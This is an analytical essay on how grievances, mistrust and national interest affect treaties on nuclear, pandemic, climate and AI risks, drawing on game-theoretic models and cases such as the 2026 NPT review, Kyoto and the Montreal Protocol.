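# How grievances and mistrust between states affect treaties on global catastrophic risks

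## What catastrophic-risk treaties ask of states, and what counts as a grievance

Nuclear war, a severe pandemic, extreme climate change and badly controlled artificial intelligence (AI) could each kill a large part of humanity. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold for a "global catastrophic risk" at the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population. Governments try to limit such risks through treaties, which bind only the states that accept them. Those states have to give something up, such as a weapon, a cheap fuel or the exclusive use of a vaccine. Many of them resent or distrust one another, and scholars disagree about how much that matters. A state that feels wronged might reject a treaty that would make it safer, or it might complain and sign anyway.

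Two meetings in one week of May 2026 show how disagreements between states can hold up work on catastrophic-risk treaties. In New York, members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended a four-week review on 22 May without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a line saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line, while Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. In Geneva, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) gave themselves up to another year to settle how countries that provide dangerous viruses should share in the resulting vaccines, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth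 World Health Assembly* (2026). Until they settle this, no state can sign the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in 2025.

### Grievance, mistrust and money

A grievance is a state's belief that others have wronged it or are treating it unfairly, whether or not the belief is justified. Mistrust is doubt that another state will keep its side of an agreement. In the New York quarrel, Iran's complaint about the attacks was a grievance. The American position on Iran seems closer to mistrust, since the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

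Grievance and mistrust often occur together, but a state can have one without the other. A poor country can expect a rich one to honour a vaccine contract in full and still think the terms are unfair. Two nuclear powers can agree that equal ceilings on warheads are fair while each suspects the other of hiding some. A state can also have a grievance when no promise has been broken. When Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, the disease reached other countries before they could defend themselves. Yet China had no legal duty to report it, because the international health rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The economist Scott Barrett makes this point in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

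Mistrust can also spread from one dispute to a whole group of states and to unrelated negotiations, which is called generalised mistrust. The more common this is, the more likely it is that a quarrel over vaccines would reduce support for a treaty on AI.

Much of the quarrelling is about money, and the terms are easily confused. Burden-sharing is how states divide the costs of a common effort. Compensation is payment for past or continuing harm. A side payment is money, technology or some other benefit that makes joining a treaty worthwhile for a state. Economists tend to blur the last two. Barrett describes side payments as "compensating payments", and writes that the 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, "compensated" developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Under the definitions above, that was a side payment, because it was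 meant to leave those countries no worse off for joining and settled no claim for damage. The same sum could serve either purpose, but compensation implies that the payer did wrong. A rich government may therefore offer the money but refuse to call it compensation, and an aggrieved government may care more about what the payment is called than about the money.

### What a grievance could change

A grievance could lead a state to refuse to join a treaty, which is the most visible outcome. An aggrieved state could also join and hold out for weaker terms, break the rules, leave later, or block agreement at the meetings where members review how the treaty is working. Evidence about one of these outcomes is of little use for judging the others. "Participation" means signing and ratifying a treaty and remaining in it. "Depth" is how much more the treaty requires states to do than they would have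 done without it.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries, had several of these problems. The United States never ratified it. China joined but had no duty to cut its emissions. Canada ratified it, but its emissions were more than 30 per cent above its limit, according to *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary published in Resources after the 2007 Bali climate conference. In 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave. A more serious criticism in the same commentary is that the treaty was too shallow, because global emissions would have kept rising even if every country had joined and complied perfectly. The parent climate convention of 1992 is the standard example of a shallow treaty that almost every state has joined. It only encouraged members to stabilise their emissions.

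The most natural test of whether grievances matter is whether aggrieved states break their treaties more often, but this test is unreliable because treaties differ in depth, or how much they require. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but warned against taking comfort from this because states often write treaties that require little of them. Grievances could therefore weaken a treaty before anyone signs it, as negotiators water down the text until the unhappy parties can accept it, and the compliance record would still look excellent. Wide membership can mislead in the same way. Barrett thought negotiators had to dilute Kyoto to get countries to join. Under the WHO constitution, health regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them, so a state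 can become a party by doing nothing.

Failed review meetings are also hard to interpret, because a blocked document harms a treaty but is only weak evidence that states are about to leave it. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 reviews each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The Arms Control Association reports that members expressed general support for the treaty throughout the 2026 meeting, although the conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

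### Why states hold back even without a grievance

A state may refuse a treaty without feeling wronged. Protection from a global catastrophe is mostly a public good, meaning that one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's and no country can be excluded for failing to contribute. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, or benefit while leaving others to contribute. National governments address this problem at home by taxing people, but no world government can tax states.

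Free-riding often takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett's example is the United States and Canada polluting the Great Lakes. Each country is better off if both clean up than if both pollute, but each does best if it pollutes while the other cleans up. Each is therefore better off polluting, whatever the other does. Trust does not solve this problem, because a country that is certain its neighbour will clean up still gains by polluting.

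Threats can help. Two countries can agree that each will cut its pollution only as long as the other does, and the threat to resume polluting is believable. With many countries the threat tends to fail, because those that resume polluting to punish one defector also hurt themselves and each other. For example, other countries went ahead with Kyoto after the United States stayed out. Without an authority to compel countries, a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

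In an assurance game, by contrast, each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to do so. Eradicating a disease can work like this. While the disease is common abroad, a country may see little point in paying to eliminate it at home. Once every other country has eliminated it, the last one has a strong reason to do the same, because everyone can then stop vaccinating. Barrett thinks smallpox was a case of this kind. If the last country would still lose by eliminating the disease, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma instead. In an assurance game, mistrust alone can prevent cooperation, because even when all the parties want the common result, each holds back if it doubts the rest.

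The two games are harder to tell apart when states deal with each other repeatedly. Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that, according to the standard theory, states can then sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to retaliate against cheats, provided they care enough about the future. Each state's expectations about the other then matter again, as does its ability to see what the other is doing.

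### Whose refusal matters

How much harm one resentful state can do depends on the kind of protection at stake. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort supplies them. The table applies four of his five types to catastrophic risks, and its last two columns follow his summary, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduced. The table omits the fifth type, common technical standards, because it matters less here.

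| Type | Catastrophic risk | Whose refusal matters | Must states share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Asteroid strike | Only that of states able to act | If they act jointly | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Pandemic from a new or released pathogen | Any state's, however poor | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | Extreme climate change | Large emitters' | Yes, with rich states helping poor ones | Yes |
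| Mutual restraint | Nuclear war | Any state able to build or use the weapon | No | Yes |

Deflecting an asteroid depends on a single best effort. Suppose it costs *C*, and the country that gains most would receive a benefit of *B*₁. If *B*₁ > *C*, that country has reason to pay the full cost, and the resentment of the others hardly matters. If *B*₁ is smaller than *C* but the combined benefit to all countries exceeds *C*, they have to pool their money, and Barrett expects they usually would. Rhodes and Kemp find equity much less of a problem in asteroid defence than in pandemic policy.

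Weakest-link goods, such as smallpox eradication, depend on every state, so the poorest states can block them even when they would like to help and cannot. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977 in Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991; Resources expresses doubt that eradication would have succeeded after that. The way states split the cost also gave good grounds for complaint. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the American gain from eradication at about $150 million a year, while all international assistance over the roughly ten-year programme came to $98 million. Poor countries where the disease still circulated paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. Eradication still succeeded, though narrowly, but those countries also had the most to gain, at least $1 billion a year between them. The case therefore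 shows only that an unequal split of costs need not prevent success when the benefit is enormous.

Pandemics do not fit entirely into one row. Barrett counts stopping an outbreak at its source as a single best effort. But *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on catastrophic biological risk, points out that some protections, such as the antibiotics and protective equipment that states stockpile, run short. Doses held by one country are unavailable to others, so states have more reason to quarrel about fair distribution than they do in asteroid defence.

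When a problem depends on aggregate effort, a state's size determines how much its participation matters. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference, as Anomaly (2009) remarks in a review of Barrett's book. But if the United States or China refuses to take part, other countries cannot easily make up the shortfall. The refusal can even undo some of their work, because carbon-intensive industries may move to countries outside the treaty.

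Mutual restraint requires states to refrain from something, and one state's lapse can tempt its rivals. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the spread of nuclear weapons as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, in which a government most fears its neighbour's refusal. Verdier also argues that the superpowers hold the regime together with threats and bribes. This complicates the "No" in the table's cost column, because states may have to be paid to accept restraint that is free in principle. AI Impacts also classed one part of the AI problem as mutual restraint, that of keeping any government from using a superintelligent system for its own country's benefit alone.

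### Three views of the obstacle

The type of good does not determine whether a treaty will work. Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change both depend on states' aggregate effort, but the Montreal Protocol succeeded and Kyoto failed. Barrett credits Montreal's incentives, including trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty. Anomaly replies that this does not explain why negotiators wrote the two treaties so differently. Anomaly points to cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals and pressure from energy firms, and adds that some might think it unfair to charge poor countries for a problem they did little to cause.

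There are three competing explanations for such differences. The first is that inequality between states causes mistrust, which blocks agreements that would benefit all of them. The second is that states join a treaty when it serves their interests, and that their talk of fairness follows from those interests. The third is that the real obstacle is fear of being cheated, however fair the terms.

When a government calls an offer unjust, it may mean it or may be waiting for a better offer. It is hard to tell which, because its diplomats would use the same words in either case. Fearon argues that states face a bargaining problem before they face an enforcement problem, because almost any treaty can be written in many ways, the parties rank these versions differently, and each hides the least it would accept. Long delays don't prove resentment either, since states that expect to live with a deal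 for decades have more reason to hold out for good terms. A state may also object to an unequal deal for reasons other than fairness. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay on theories of international relations, describes the "realist" worry about relative gains, in which a state minds its rival gaining more because the rival may become stronger.

The views differ on what states would do. If resentment itself influences states, some will reject treaties that they believe would leave them better off, and a wrong done to them in one field will make them harder to negotiate with in another. If states act on their interests alone, a large enough side payment should persuade a state to join, with or without an apology. If a state stays out because it fears others will cheat, inspections and credible penalties should persuade it to join, even if the division of costs stays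 the same.

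## The view that inequality breeds mistrust and blocks agreement

The fullest case for this view concerns climate change. In *A Climate of Injustice*, Roberts and Parks (2006) argued that inequality between rich countries (the "North") and poor ones (the "South") had worn away the trust that a climate deal needed. In a review of the book, the philosopher Bunzl (2008) reduced their argument to four steps. The world cannot avoid a climate crisis unless the South limits the growth of its emissions. The South will cooperate only if it trusts the North. It will trust the North only if it sees the North as acting fairly. To act fairly, the North must take on the burden of its historic role in causing the problem.

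Many people think rich countries should pay more because they did most of the damage. Roberts and Parks add the causal claim that the South won't cooperate until the North acts fairly. A reader could accept either the moral claim or the causal one and reject the other.

### Why poor countries might expect a trap

Parks and Roberts gave a more detailed account four years later in *Climate Change, Social Theory and Justice* (2010), which starts from each country's place in the world economy. Many poor countries depend on exporting raw materials, whose prices are unstable and have often fallen for decades. Falling prices push exporters to sell more to earn the same money. The article cites research by Muradian and Martinez-Alier on 18 natural resources that developing countries export. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the prices of 16 fell, yet the volume of 14 rose sharply.

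After the Second World War, a group of economists in Santiago led by Raúl Prebisch developed structuralism, the theory that the way the world economy is organised keeps poor countries poor. They had noticed that Latin American industry grew when depression and war cut the region off from foreign trade, and struggled when foreign goods and investment returned. Parks and Roberts think most leaders in the developing world share the structuralist view, and that it affects how they see environmental treaties. In their account, three beliefs make agreement harder: that Northern consumption causes most global environmental problems, that a country's economic position limits what it can do about them, and that the North uses the environment as a ruse to hold back poor countries' growth. A government that holds the third belief has reason to be suspicious of even a generous offer.

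Some of this has a basis in fact. Brazil's exports embodied 56 per cent more carbon per dollar than its imports, so part of its emissions served foreign consumers. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, made the same complaint in 2008, asking people who enjoy cheap Chinese goods to remember the emissions that come with them. The Brazilian figure supports the complaint about consumption, but it is not evidence of a ruse. The causal argument hardly depends on whether these grievances are justified, because even an unjustified grievance can influence a government.

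### The missing focal point

Countries in different positions also have different ideas of what is fair. *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) reports that the United States produced around 25 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, while India and Africa produced around 3 per cent each. Many developing countries conclude from such figures that the countries that caused the problem should act first, and that those industrialising later have a right to the cheap fuel that made others rich. Small island states think the only fair deal is one that stabilises the climate at once. Cold countries want allowances for heating, and large countries want them for transport.

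Rich states have grievances too. In 1997 the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that would hurt the American economy or that set no emission limits for developing countries in the same period. Klinsky (2014), in *Social-psychology, equity and climate change negotiations*, accepts that the resolution may simply have reflected economic interest, but notes that its supporters presented it at home as a response to unfair competition. Klinsky also warns that talk of equity can help governments justify doing less.

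Parks and Roberts argue that these rival ideas leave negotiators without a focal point, game theorists' term for an outcome that everyone sees as the natural one to settle on. Suppose two countries would gain 10 between them by cooperating and nothing otherwise. Any split that gives each of them something is better for both than no deal, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which split they should choose. If both regard equal shares as fair, they can settle on 5 each. If one believes that its past suffering entitles it to 8, and the other believes that its larger contribution entitles it to 6, their claims add up to 14 and no split can satisfy both. This adds a difficulty to Fearon's bargaining problem, because each side now sees its demand as a right and may find it harder to trade away.

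A shared principle can also help when legislatures decide whether to ratify a treaty. The article quotes Müller's warning that neither the US Congress nor India's Lok Sabha will let others bully it into ratifying a deal it considers unjust.

Parks and Roberts treat the Montreal Protocol as an example of a focal point. Rich and poor countries began far apart on what a fair ozone treaty would be, and eventually accepted a principle of "compensatory justice". But the same article reports DeSombre and Kauffman's explanation that China and India secured this principle because they had a great deal of bargaining power. If that is right, the principle may only reflect what the two countries were strong enough to obtain, and Montreal fits the view that interests decide the outcome at least as well as it fits the focal-point explanation.

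Since no single principle is likely to win, the article recommends "hybrid justice", a compromise that combines several. One of the proposals it favours, Greenhouse Development Rights, would exempt poorer countries from binding emission limits until their average income approached $9,000 a head. Richer countries would cut emissions fast and help pay for development and adaptation in poorer ones. Klinsky also thinks a deal only has to feel "fair enough", but doubts that one formula can cover everything. People find it easier to say who caused emissions than who should pay for adapting to their effects, so arguments from responsibility may persuade more countries on emission cuts than on adaptation.

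The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not fit the theory well. States reached it without settling on a fairness principle, by letting each country write its own pledge and attaching no formal penalty for missing it. The lack of a focal point evidently does not rule out a treaty, though it may have made this one less demanding. EcoEquity, an advocacy group on whose board Roberts has served, argues that national pledges are weak because rich countries have not delivered a breakthrough on finance. This argument concerns how much states pledge, and it is easier to defend than the claim that inequality prevents agreement altogether.

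### From rival principles to lost trust

States that cannot agree on the rules also have trouble predicting one another. In Bali in 2007, climate negotiators agreed on a plan that promised "a shared vision for long-term cooperative action". Roberts and Parks (2011) recount in *A "shared vision"?* that within a year the negotiators were contesting nearly every word of it. China, for example, saw no point in discussing a long-term goal until rich countries had clear medium-term targets. Broken or doubtful promises make the next promise harder to believe, which is why Brookings (2015) warned that rich states would lose credibility if they used generous accounting to show that they had met their climate finance goal.

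The best direct evidence that such doubts grow into generalised mistrust is modest. *From Disparity to Sustainability* (Hanson and Reboredo, 2024) describes De Beuf's study of representatives of sub-Saharan African countries, which found that rich countries' broken finance promises had also soured the representatives' opinions of other finance bodies, such as the Green Climate Fund. Mistrust had spread from states to an institution but stayed within climate finance, so the study is only weak evidence that a quarrel over climate finance could damage talks on nuclear weapons.

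Interviews with people who attend the climate talks give a more mixed picture. In *The role of trust in the international climate negotiations*, Schroeder, Beyers and colleagues (2025) found that delegates at least partly trusted each other as people but had little trust in the institutions and the process. One government delegate from Asia called the United States "one of the few countries I trust", because its negotiators have clear mandates and are open about them. Inequality had not stopped this delegate from trusting a rich country. Another interviewee thought trust had collapsed in the last days of the 2009 Copenhagen conference, when President Obama announced a deal without the knowledge of people who believed they were the decision makers. The immediate cause was secrecy, but exclusion may do more harm where relations are already bad. Klinsky argues that fair procedure matters most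 when there is mistrust and uncertainty. The 2025 study used only 11 interviews, five of them with observers, so it can suggest how trust breaks down but not how often.

In the last step of the argument, states accept outcomes that hurt everyone. Parks and Roberts suggest that leaders who feel cheated may try to punish their opponents whatever the consequences, and that a weak state that expects to be exploited may harm itself to uphold a principle. This step is the most important, because the earlier ones alone might only make bargaining slow and bitter. It also has the least evidence behind it. The article supports it with other scholars' theories about how states behave, and names no treaty that a government rejected against its own interests.

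### Why climate talks could not stand alone

Parks and Roberts think attempts to "ring-fence" climate talks from other disputes, as diplomats usually try to do with difficult negotiations, are unlikely to succeed because the mistrust comes largely from outside the talks. If a government has learned from its experience of trade, investment, debt and patent rules that rich countries write rules for their own benefit, it will expect the same of a climate treaty. Concessions in the climate talks would not change that experience.

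Jones gives a more material reason. Investment agreements let foreign companies challenge carbon taxes or the refusal of drilling permits before international tribunals, and poorer states have less money to defend such cases. By 2018, debt repayments took more than 10 per cent of government revenue in developing countries on average, leaving less for clean energy and flood defences. Patents have reduced imports of solar technology into countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

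The obstacles created by debt and patent rules would slow a poor country down even if it trusted the North completely. They are good reasons to reform those rules, but they don't show that mistrust spreads from one negotiation to another. Linking the subjects also makes agreement harder, because each added subject gives negotiators more to disagree about and more domestic lobbies to satisfy.

### Costly signals

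Roberts and Parks propose that rich states make the first move and give more than they get back. Negotiators normally trade concessions of similar value, but this works badly under deep mrust because each side suspects that the other's offer is a trick. Roberts and Parks therefore call for signals of reassurance that are "discernible, irrevocable, noncontingent, and costly" (quoted in Bunzl). The South must be able to see the concession, and the North must be unable to take it back or make it depend on an immediate return. A costly concession is informative because a state that planned to exploit its partners would have little reason to make it.

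Parks and Roberts name several concessions by rich countries that might signal good faith. Rich countries could reduce their farm subsidies and the tariffs that rise the more poor countries process their raw materials. They could pay into a fund that protects exporters from price collapses, or give developing countries more say in international financial institutions. Developing countries can send such signals too. Parks and Roberts suggest that the ambitious promises China and Brazil made before Copenhagen might have required enough sacrifice to start reducing the distrust.

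Bunzl doubts that this differs from clever bargaining. He argues that negotiators who expect to meet again have a strategic reason to be fair, and that the book never explains why trust based on moral grounds should work better than trust based on strategy. He also notes that the Chinese and Indian negotiators it quotes were bargaining hard for compensation. He thinks the trust of most poor countries does not matter for the climate, because only large emitters such as China and India can change the outcome. That objection would not apply to pandemics, where any state's failure to contain an outbreak can endanger the others.

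Parks and Roberts also acknowledge that the concessions would be hard to get, because they would have to come from governments that seldom act against their short-term interests. They place their hope in campaigners and sympathetic officials, who had earlier helped to win debt relief for poor countries and to turn the dispute over HIV drug patents into one about human rights. They concede that climate justice would be harder to achieve, because it could cost Western taxpayers far more.

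### Injustice as a cause of catastrophic risk

Some researchers on catastrophic risk argue more broadly that injustice increases the danger itself, as well as making it harder to negotiate about. On this view, a fairer world would be safer even if no treaty changed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, holds that global injustice helps cause hazards such as climate change and conflict, leaves people more exposed to them, obstructs sensible policy and slows recovery.

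Jones applies the idea to climate diplomacy, arguing that the United States, Britain and the European Union long played down their greater responsibility for warming, and that this mainly undermined trust and delayed action by all countries. Jones recommends that governments address justice from the start when they take up newer risks. The lesson is plausible, but it comes from one case, and the expense of cutting emissions could alone explain much of the delay. Jones calls for research on whether the argument extends to nuclear, biological and AI risks.

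*Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk* makes the related argument that inequality within societies destroys trust and the sharing of information, and so makes collective action harder. It adds that democracies, especially those with low inequality, suffer far fewer deaths in disasters. These claims bear more on how well a country copes with a catastrophe than on whether governments will sign treaties with one another, since a very equal country may still distrust its neighbours.

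Social psychologists have studied a mechanism that might connect the two levels. People sort themselves into "us" and "them", and inequality makes them more aware of the division. Hanson and Reboredo propose that labels such as "developed" and "developing" create such groups in climate politics. Each group's shared identity shapes how its members judge a policy's fairness, which affects whether they adopt the policy and carry it out. They list seven conditions that make cooperation between groups more likely, including equal status, fair procedures, a common goal and a partner with a record of cooperating.

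The psychological research behind the framework suggests that groups need equal status only within the meeting, not outside it. If that holds for diplomats, good chairing and equal voting might achieve some of what Parks and Roberts expected only from reform of the world economy. But Hanson and Reboredo offer the framework as a guide for research and do not test it, and they caution against treating states as people. A delegate who feels respected may still have orders from home to refuse an agreement.

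### What would tell this view apart

Only this view among the three predicts that governments will reject deals they know would leave them better off. A refusal supports the view only if it lasts, because a state holding out for better terms also refuses at first.

Spillover of mistrust between unrelated issues is harder to recognise, because governments also block one agreement to win a concession on another. Such tactical linkage should end once the government gets what it wanted, and should seldom appear where it has nothing to gain, whereas mistrust would persist in both situations. Trust should spread between issues too, but the record is discouraging. Hanson and Reboredo ask why the success of the Montreal Protocol never grew into a spiral of cooperation on climate, and suggest that ozone may have been too narrow an issue.

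Finally, if the theory is right, acknowledgement should achieve something that money cannot. Parks and Roberts want each side to admit publicly that the other's account of the world is partly right and partly wrong, and they think rich states could act on the South's complaints without agreeing about how the problems arose. By the theory's own standard, though, an admission should work only if it puts the state making it at some disadvantage, for instance by exposing it to claims for compensation. It would then be hard to separate the effect of the admission from the effect of the expected payment.

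### Resentment or lack of capacity

Finding that poorer countries join fewer treaties would not show that mistrust kept them away, because they may lack the lawyers, scientists and money to take part. Inequality could produce both resentment and this lack of capacity. Parks and Roberts write of inequality's effect on states' "willingness and ability" to cooperate, and in their earlier study of ratification, from 2004, they also tried to explain preferences and capabilities together.

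Low capacity and resentment should have some different effects. Low capacity should hold a state back from any demanding treaty, even one it considers fair, and training or extra staff should help. Resentment should matter more where the terms look unjust, and should affect capable states too. The Senate had ample legal expertise when it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, and China and India had enough expertise to negotiate hard for years. But capable states with grievances usually also have large economic interests at stake, so these cases rule out incapacity without showing that resentment was the cause.

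Low capacity can also cause resentment. Rich countries send large teams of skilled negotiators to climate conferences, while poor ones can send only a few, who cannot follow every meeting and may come to feel that others have made decisions without them. If so, paying for more delegates would both add capacity and remove a grievance. This might well bring more states into a treaty, but researchers could not tell from its success whether low capacity or resentment had kept those states out.

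## The view that interests decide and demands for justice get in the way

Economists who study treaties have a theory that can explain why a state would stay out of a treaty that would benefit it, even if it resents no other state and has the lawyers and other capacity it needs to take part. Some legal scholars also assume that states pursue their own interests, and add that demands for justice make cooperation more likely to fail.

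### Why only three countries sign

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much a treaty can achieve when no outside authority can enforce it. In both of his models, one of which is an infinitely repeated game, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a simpler version, a prisoner's dilemma with many identical countries, which makes the reasoning easier to follow.

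Suppose there are *N* = 100 countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost *c* = 2.5, and each cut gives a benefit *b* = 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country acting alone would pay 2.5 for a benefit of 1, so it keeps polluting, although its cut would be worth 100 to the world. If every country cut its pollution, each would gain 100 − 2.5 = 97.5.

In Barrett's treaty game, countries first decide independently whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider does what is best for itself, which here means polluting. If *k* countries join and cut, each member gets *k* − 2.5. Two members would lose 0.5 each by cutting, so they would agree not to. Three members would gain 0.5 each, so they would cut.

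| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do not cut) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 97.5 | – | 99 |

A treaty that cuts any pollution is stable only with three members. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting, and the leaver gets nothing instead of 0.5. An outsider would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 3 without cutting. In a treaty of four, any member can double its gain by leaving, because the other three will keep cutting.

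After costs, the three cuts are worth 292.5 to the world, 3 per cent of the 9,750 that full cooperation would bring. The 97 countries outside the treaty receive 291 of it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that, at this ratio of cost to benefit, the treaty has three members whenever there are three or more countries.

No country in this example has a grievance, because all are equally rich and equally to blame. Mistrust plays no part either, because each country correctly predicts what the others will do. The outcome is still unfair, since the members bear all the costs and gain a sixth as much as the outsiders. Inequity aversion, the willingness to give up some gain to avoid an unequal outcome, might deter even the three members from joining, but the treaty has only three members without it.

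### Why payments alone do not help

Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that by paying reluctant countries, negotiators can usually divide the gains so that every country is better off than it would be with no treaty. He thinks it is harder to stop countries from leaving, and that payments alone have "virtually no effect" on this problem.

The example shows why. A treaty of 100 members has 9,750 to share out. Each member could get 99 by leaving while the others stayed, so keeping them all would take 9,900. However the members divide the money, they are 150 short. A treaty of three could gain by paying a fourth country to join, because the fourth country's cut would be worth 3 to the three members together and it would need only slightly more than 1.5 to join. But each of the original three would then do better by leaving, so the payment works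 only if something binds them.

Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut their emissions to getting them to pay. The threat of trade restrictions enforced the treaty. He criticises Kyoto's negotiators for settling targets and timetables before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

Barrett also gives fairness a role that the theory does not explain. Some countries damage the environment but have no interest in protecting it, and he thinks it would not necessarily be fair to force them to join a treaty by threatening their trade. In his account, the Montreal payments helped make the threat "fair". If states cared only about their own gains, a threat would need to be credible and large, but it would not need to be fair.

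### When larger treaties are possible

The number three comes from the figures in the example, because the stable treaty in this model has the smallest whole number of members above *c*/*b*. If the cost of a cut rises to 50.5, the treaty has 51 members, but the gain from full cooperation falls to 4,950. Barrett found in a 1998 paper that three countries can be "too many" for some problems, while for others even 200 is a "small" number. In an article the following year, he called it "depressing" that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains. In those cases, deterring free-riders takes heavy penalties, and the threat to impose them is often not believable.

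Many economists have since tried to avoid this result. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of these attempts. The early models typically produced treaties with two or three members. Larger treaties become possible if countries foresee that their own departure may cause others to leave, or if a country loses something by leaving. Differences between countries can also help, as *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) notes. But the review describes a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large treaties are stable only if they include countries that contribute little, so membership grows much more than emissions fall.

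Models of this kind can also produce a divide between rich and poor countries without assuming any resentment. In Cai, Cui and colleagues' *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), advanced regions form the core of a climate coalition, and emerging and developing regions do most of the joining and leaving. As the world warms, members must keep their emissions further below those of outsiders, so staying out becomes more attractive and the coalition shrinks. Developing countries that leave in this model are responding only to costs and benefits, though an observer might blame a grievance.

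For catastrophic risks, much depends on whether states know where the danger begins. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) analyses a game in which six players with €40 each must together contribute €120, or each faces a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever it has left. A treaty can set each player's contribution at €20. If one player leaves, the other five do best by contributing €84 in total. The leaver then keeps €4 if it pays the missing €36, or €4 on average if it pays nothing. Either is worse than the €20 it would have kept as a member, so all six stay.

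In that game, the danger of catastrophe is enough to make states comply with the treaty. If nobody knows the threshold, however, each contribution only makes disaster a little less likely, and states normally free-ride again. Barrett found that uncertainty about the threshold matters much more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be.

### International Paretianism

In *International Paretianism* (2013), University of Chicago law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach turn the premise of self-interest into a rule for judging proposed treaties. They hold that a treaty must make at least one state better off and leave no member worse off than it is now. Each state judges for itself whether it is better or worse off, and may count moral aims among its interests.

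The rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is meant to exclude proposals that states would reject, so that negotiators can concentrate on the rest. It is not an ethical rule. A government that cares little about most of its citizens might join a treaty that harms them, and that treaty would still satisfy the rule.

One popular proposal for a climate treaty would give every person in the world an equal right to emit greenhouse gases. Others would make rich countries pay for past emissions, or use the treaty to redistribute wealth. Posner and Weisbach think such plans would leave some rich states worse off, so those states would refuse. They do not believe the United States would accept a treaty that gave it $50 billion in climate benefits at a cost of $150 billion. They add that supporters of equal emission rights rarely propose sharing the oil and minerals inside each country's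 borders. They suspect these supporters know states would never agree to that, and they see no reason why states would agree to share the atmosphere equally either.

Posner and Weisbach's evidence is the record of existing treaties. Most deal with routine matters such as extradition and tax, where each side gets something it wants. The United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol after concluding that even acting alone would serve its interest. They argue that even human rights treaties fit this pattern, because most liberal democracies didn't have to change their practices and authoritarian states mostly ignored what they had signed.

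This record shows that states rarely sign treaties they expect to lose from. It is less useful for judging whether grievances prevent agreement, because it leaves out any treaty that resentment blocked. The compliance record that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about has the same weakness.

Posner and Weisbach also argue that trying to right past wrongs through a treaty harms the people it is meant to help. Cutting emissions would prevent more damage than it costs, creating a surplus that states can share. The surplus is limited, but what people might think they are owed for a moral wrong is "potentially unlimited". If the claims exceed the surplus, no treaty can satisfy both the states making them and the states that would pay. Warming then continues and poor countries suffer most, a prospect they call "a cruel irony" in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice* (quoted in Bernstein 2015,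 *Climate Change and Justice*).

They don't deny that rich people have duties to poor ones. They think rich countries are willing to give away a small and roughly fixed share of their income, and that a cheap, efficient climate treaty would leave more of it for ordinary aid. If that share is fixed, adding redistribution to a climate treaty would mostly move money from one form of help to another. The argument is weaker if a treaty can lead rich countries to give more than they otherwise would.

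### Two claims that pull apart

Writers who take this view often conflate two claims. The first is that fairness does not influence states, which join whichever treaties serve their interests and describe their choice in moral language. The second is that demanding fairness does influence states and makes them harder to satisfy.

Posner and Weisbach argue both that interests decide which treaties states accept and that demands for justice get in the way. They do not expect Americans to accept a heavy burden on moral grounds, because in their reading of history no people has ever defined its national interest so broadly. Yet they warn that moral arguments could derail a treaty by persuading Indians, Chinese and Brazilians that they deserve a large part of the surplus, which implies that fairness has some influence.

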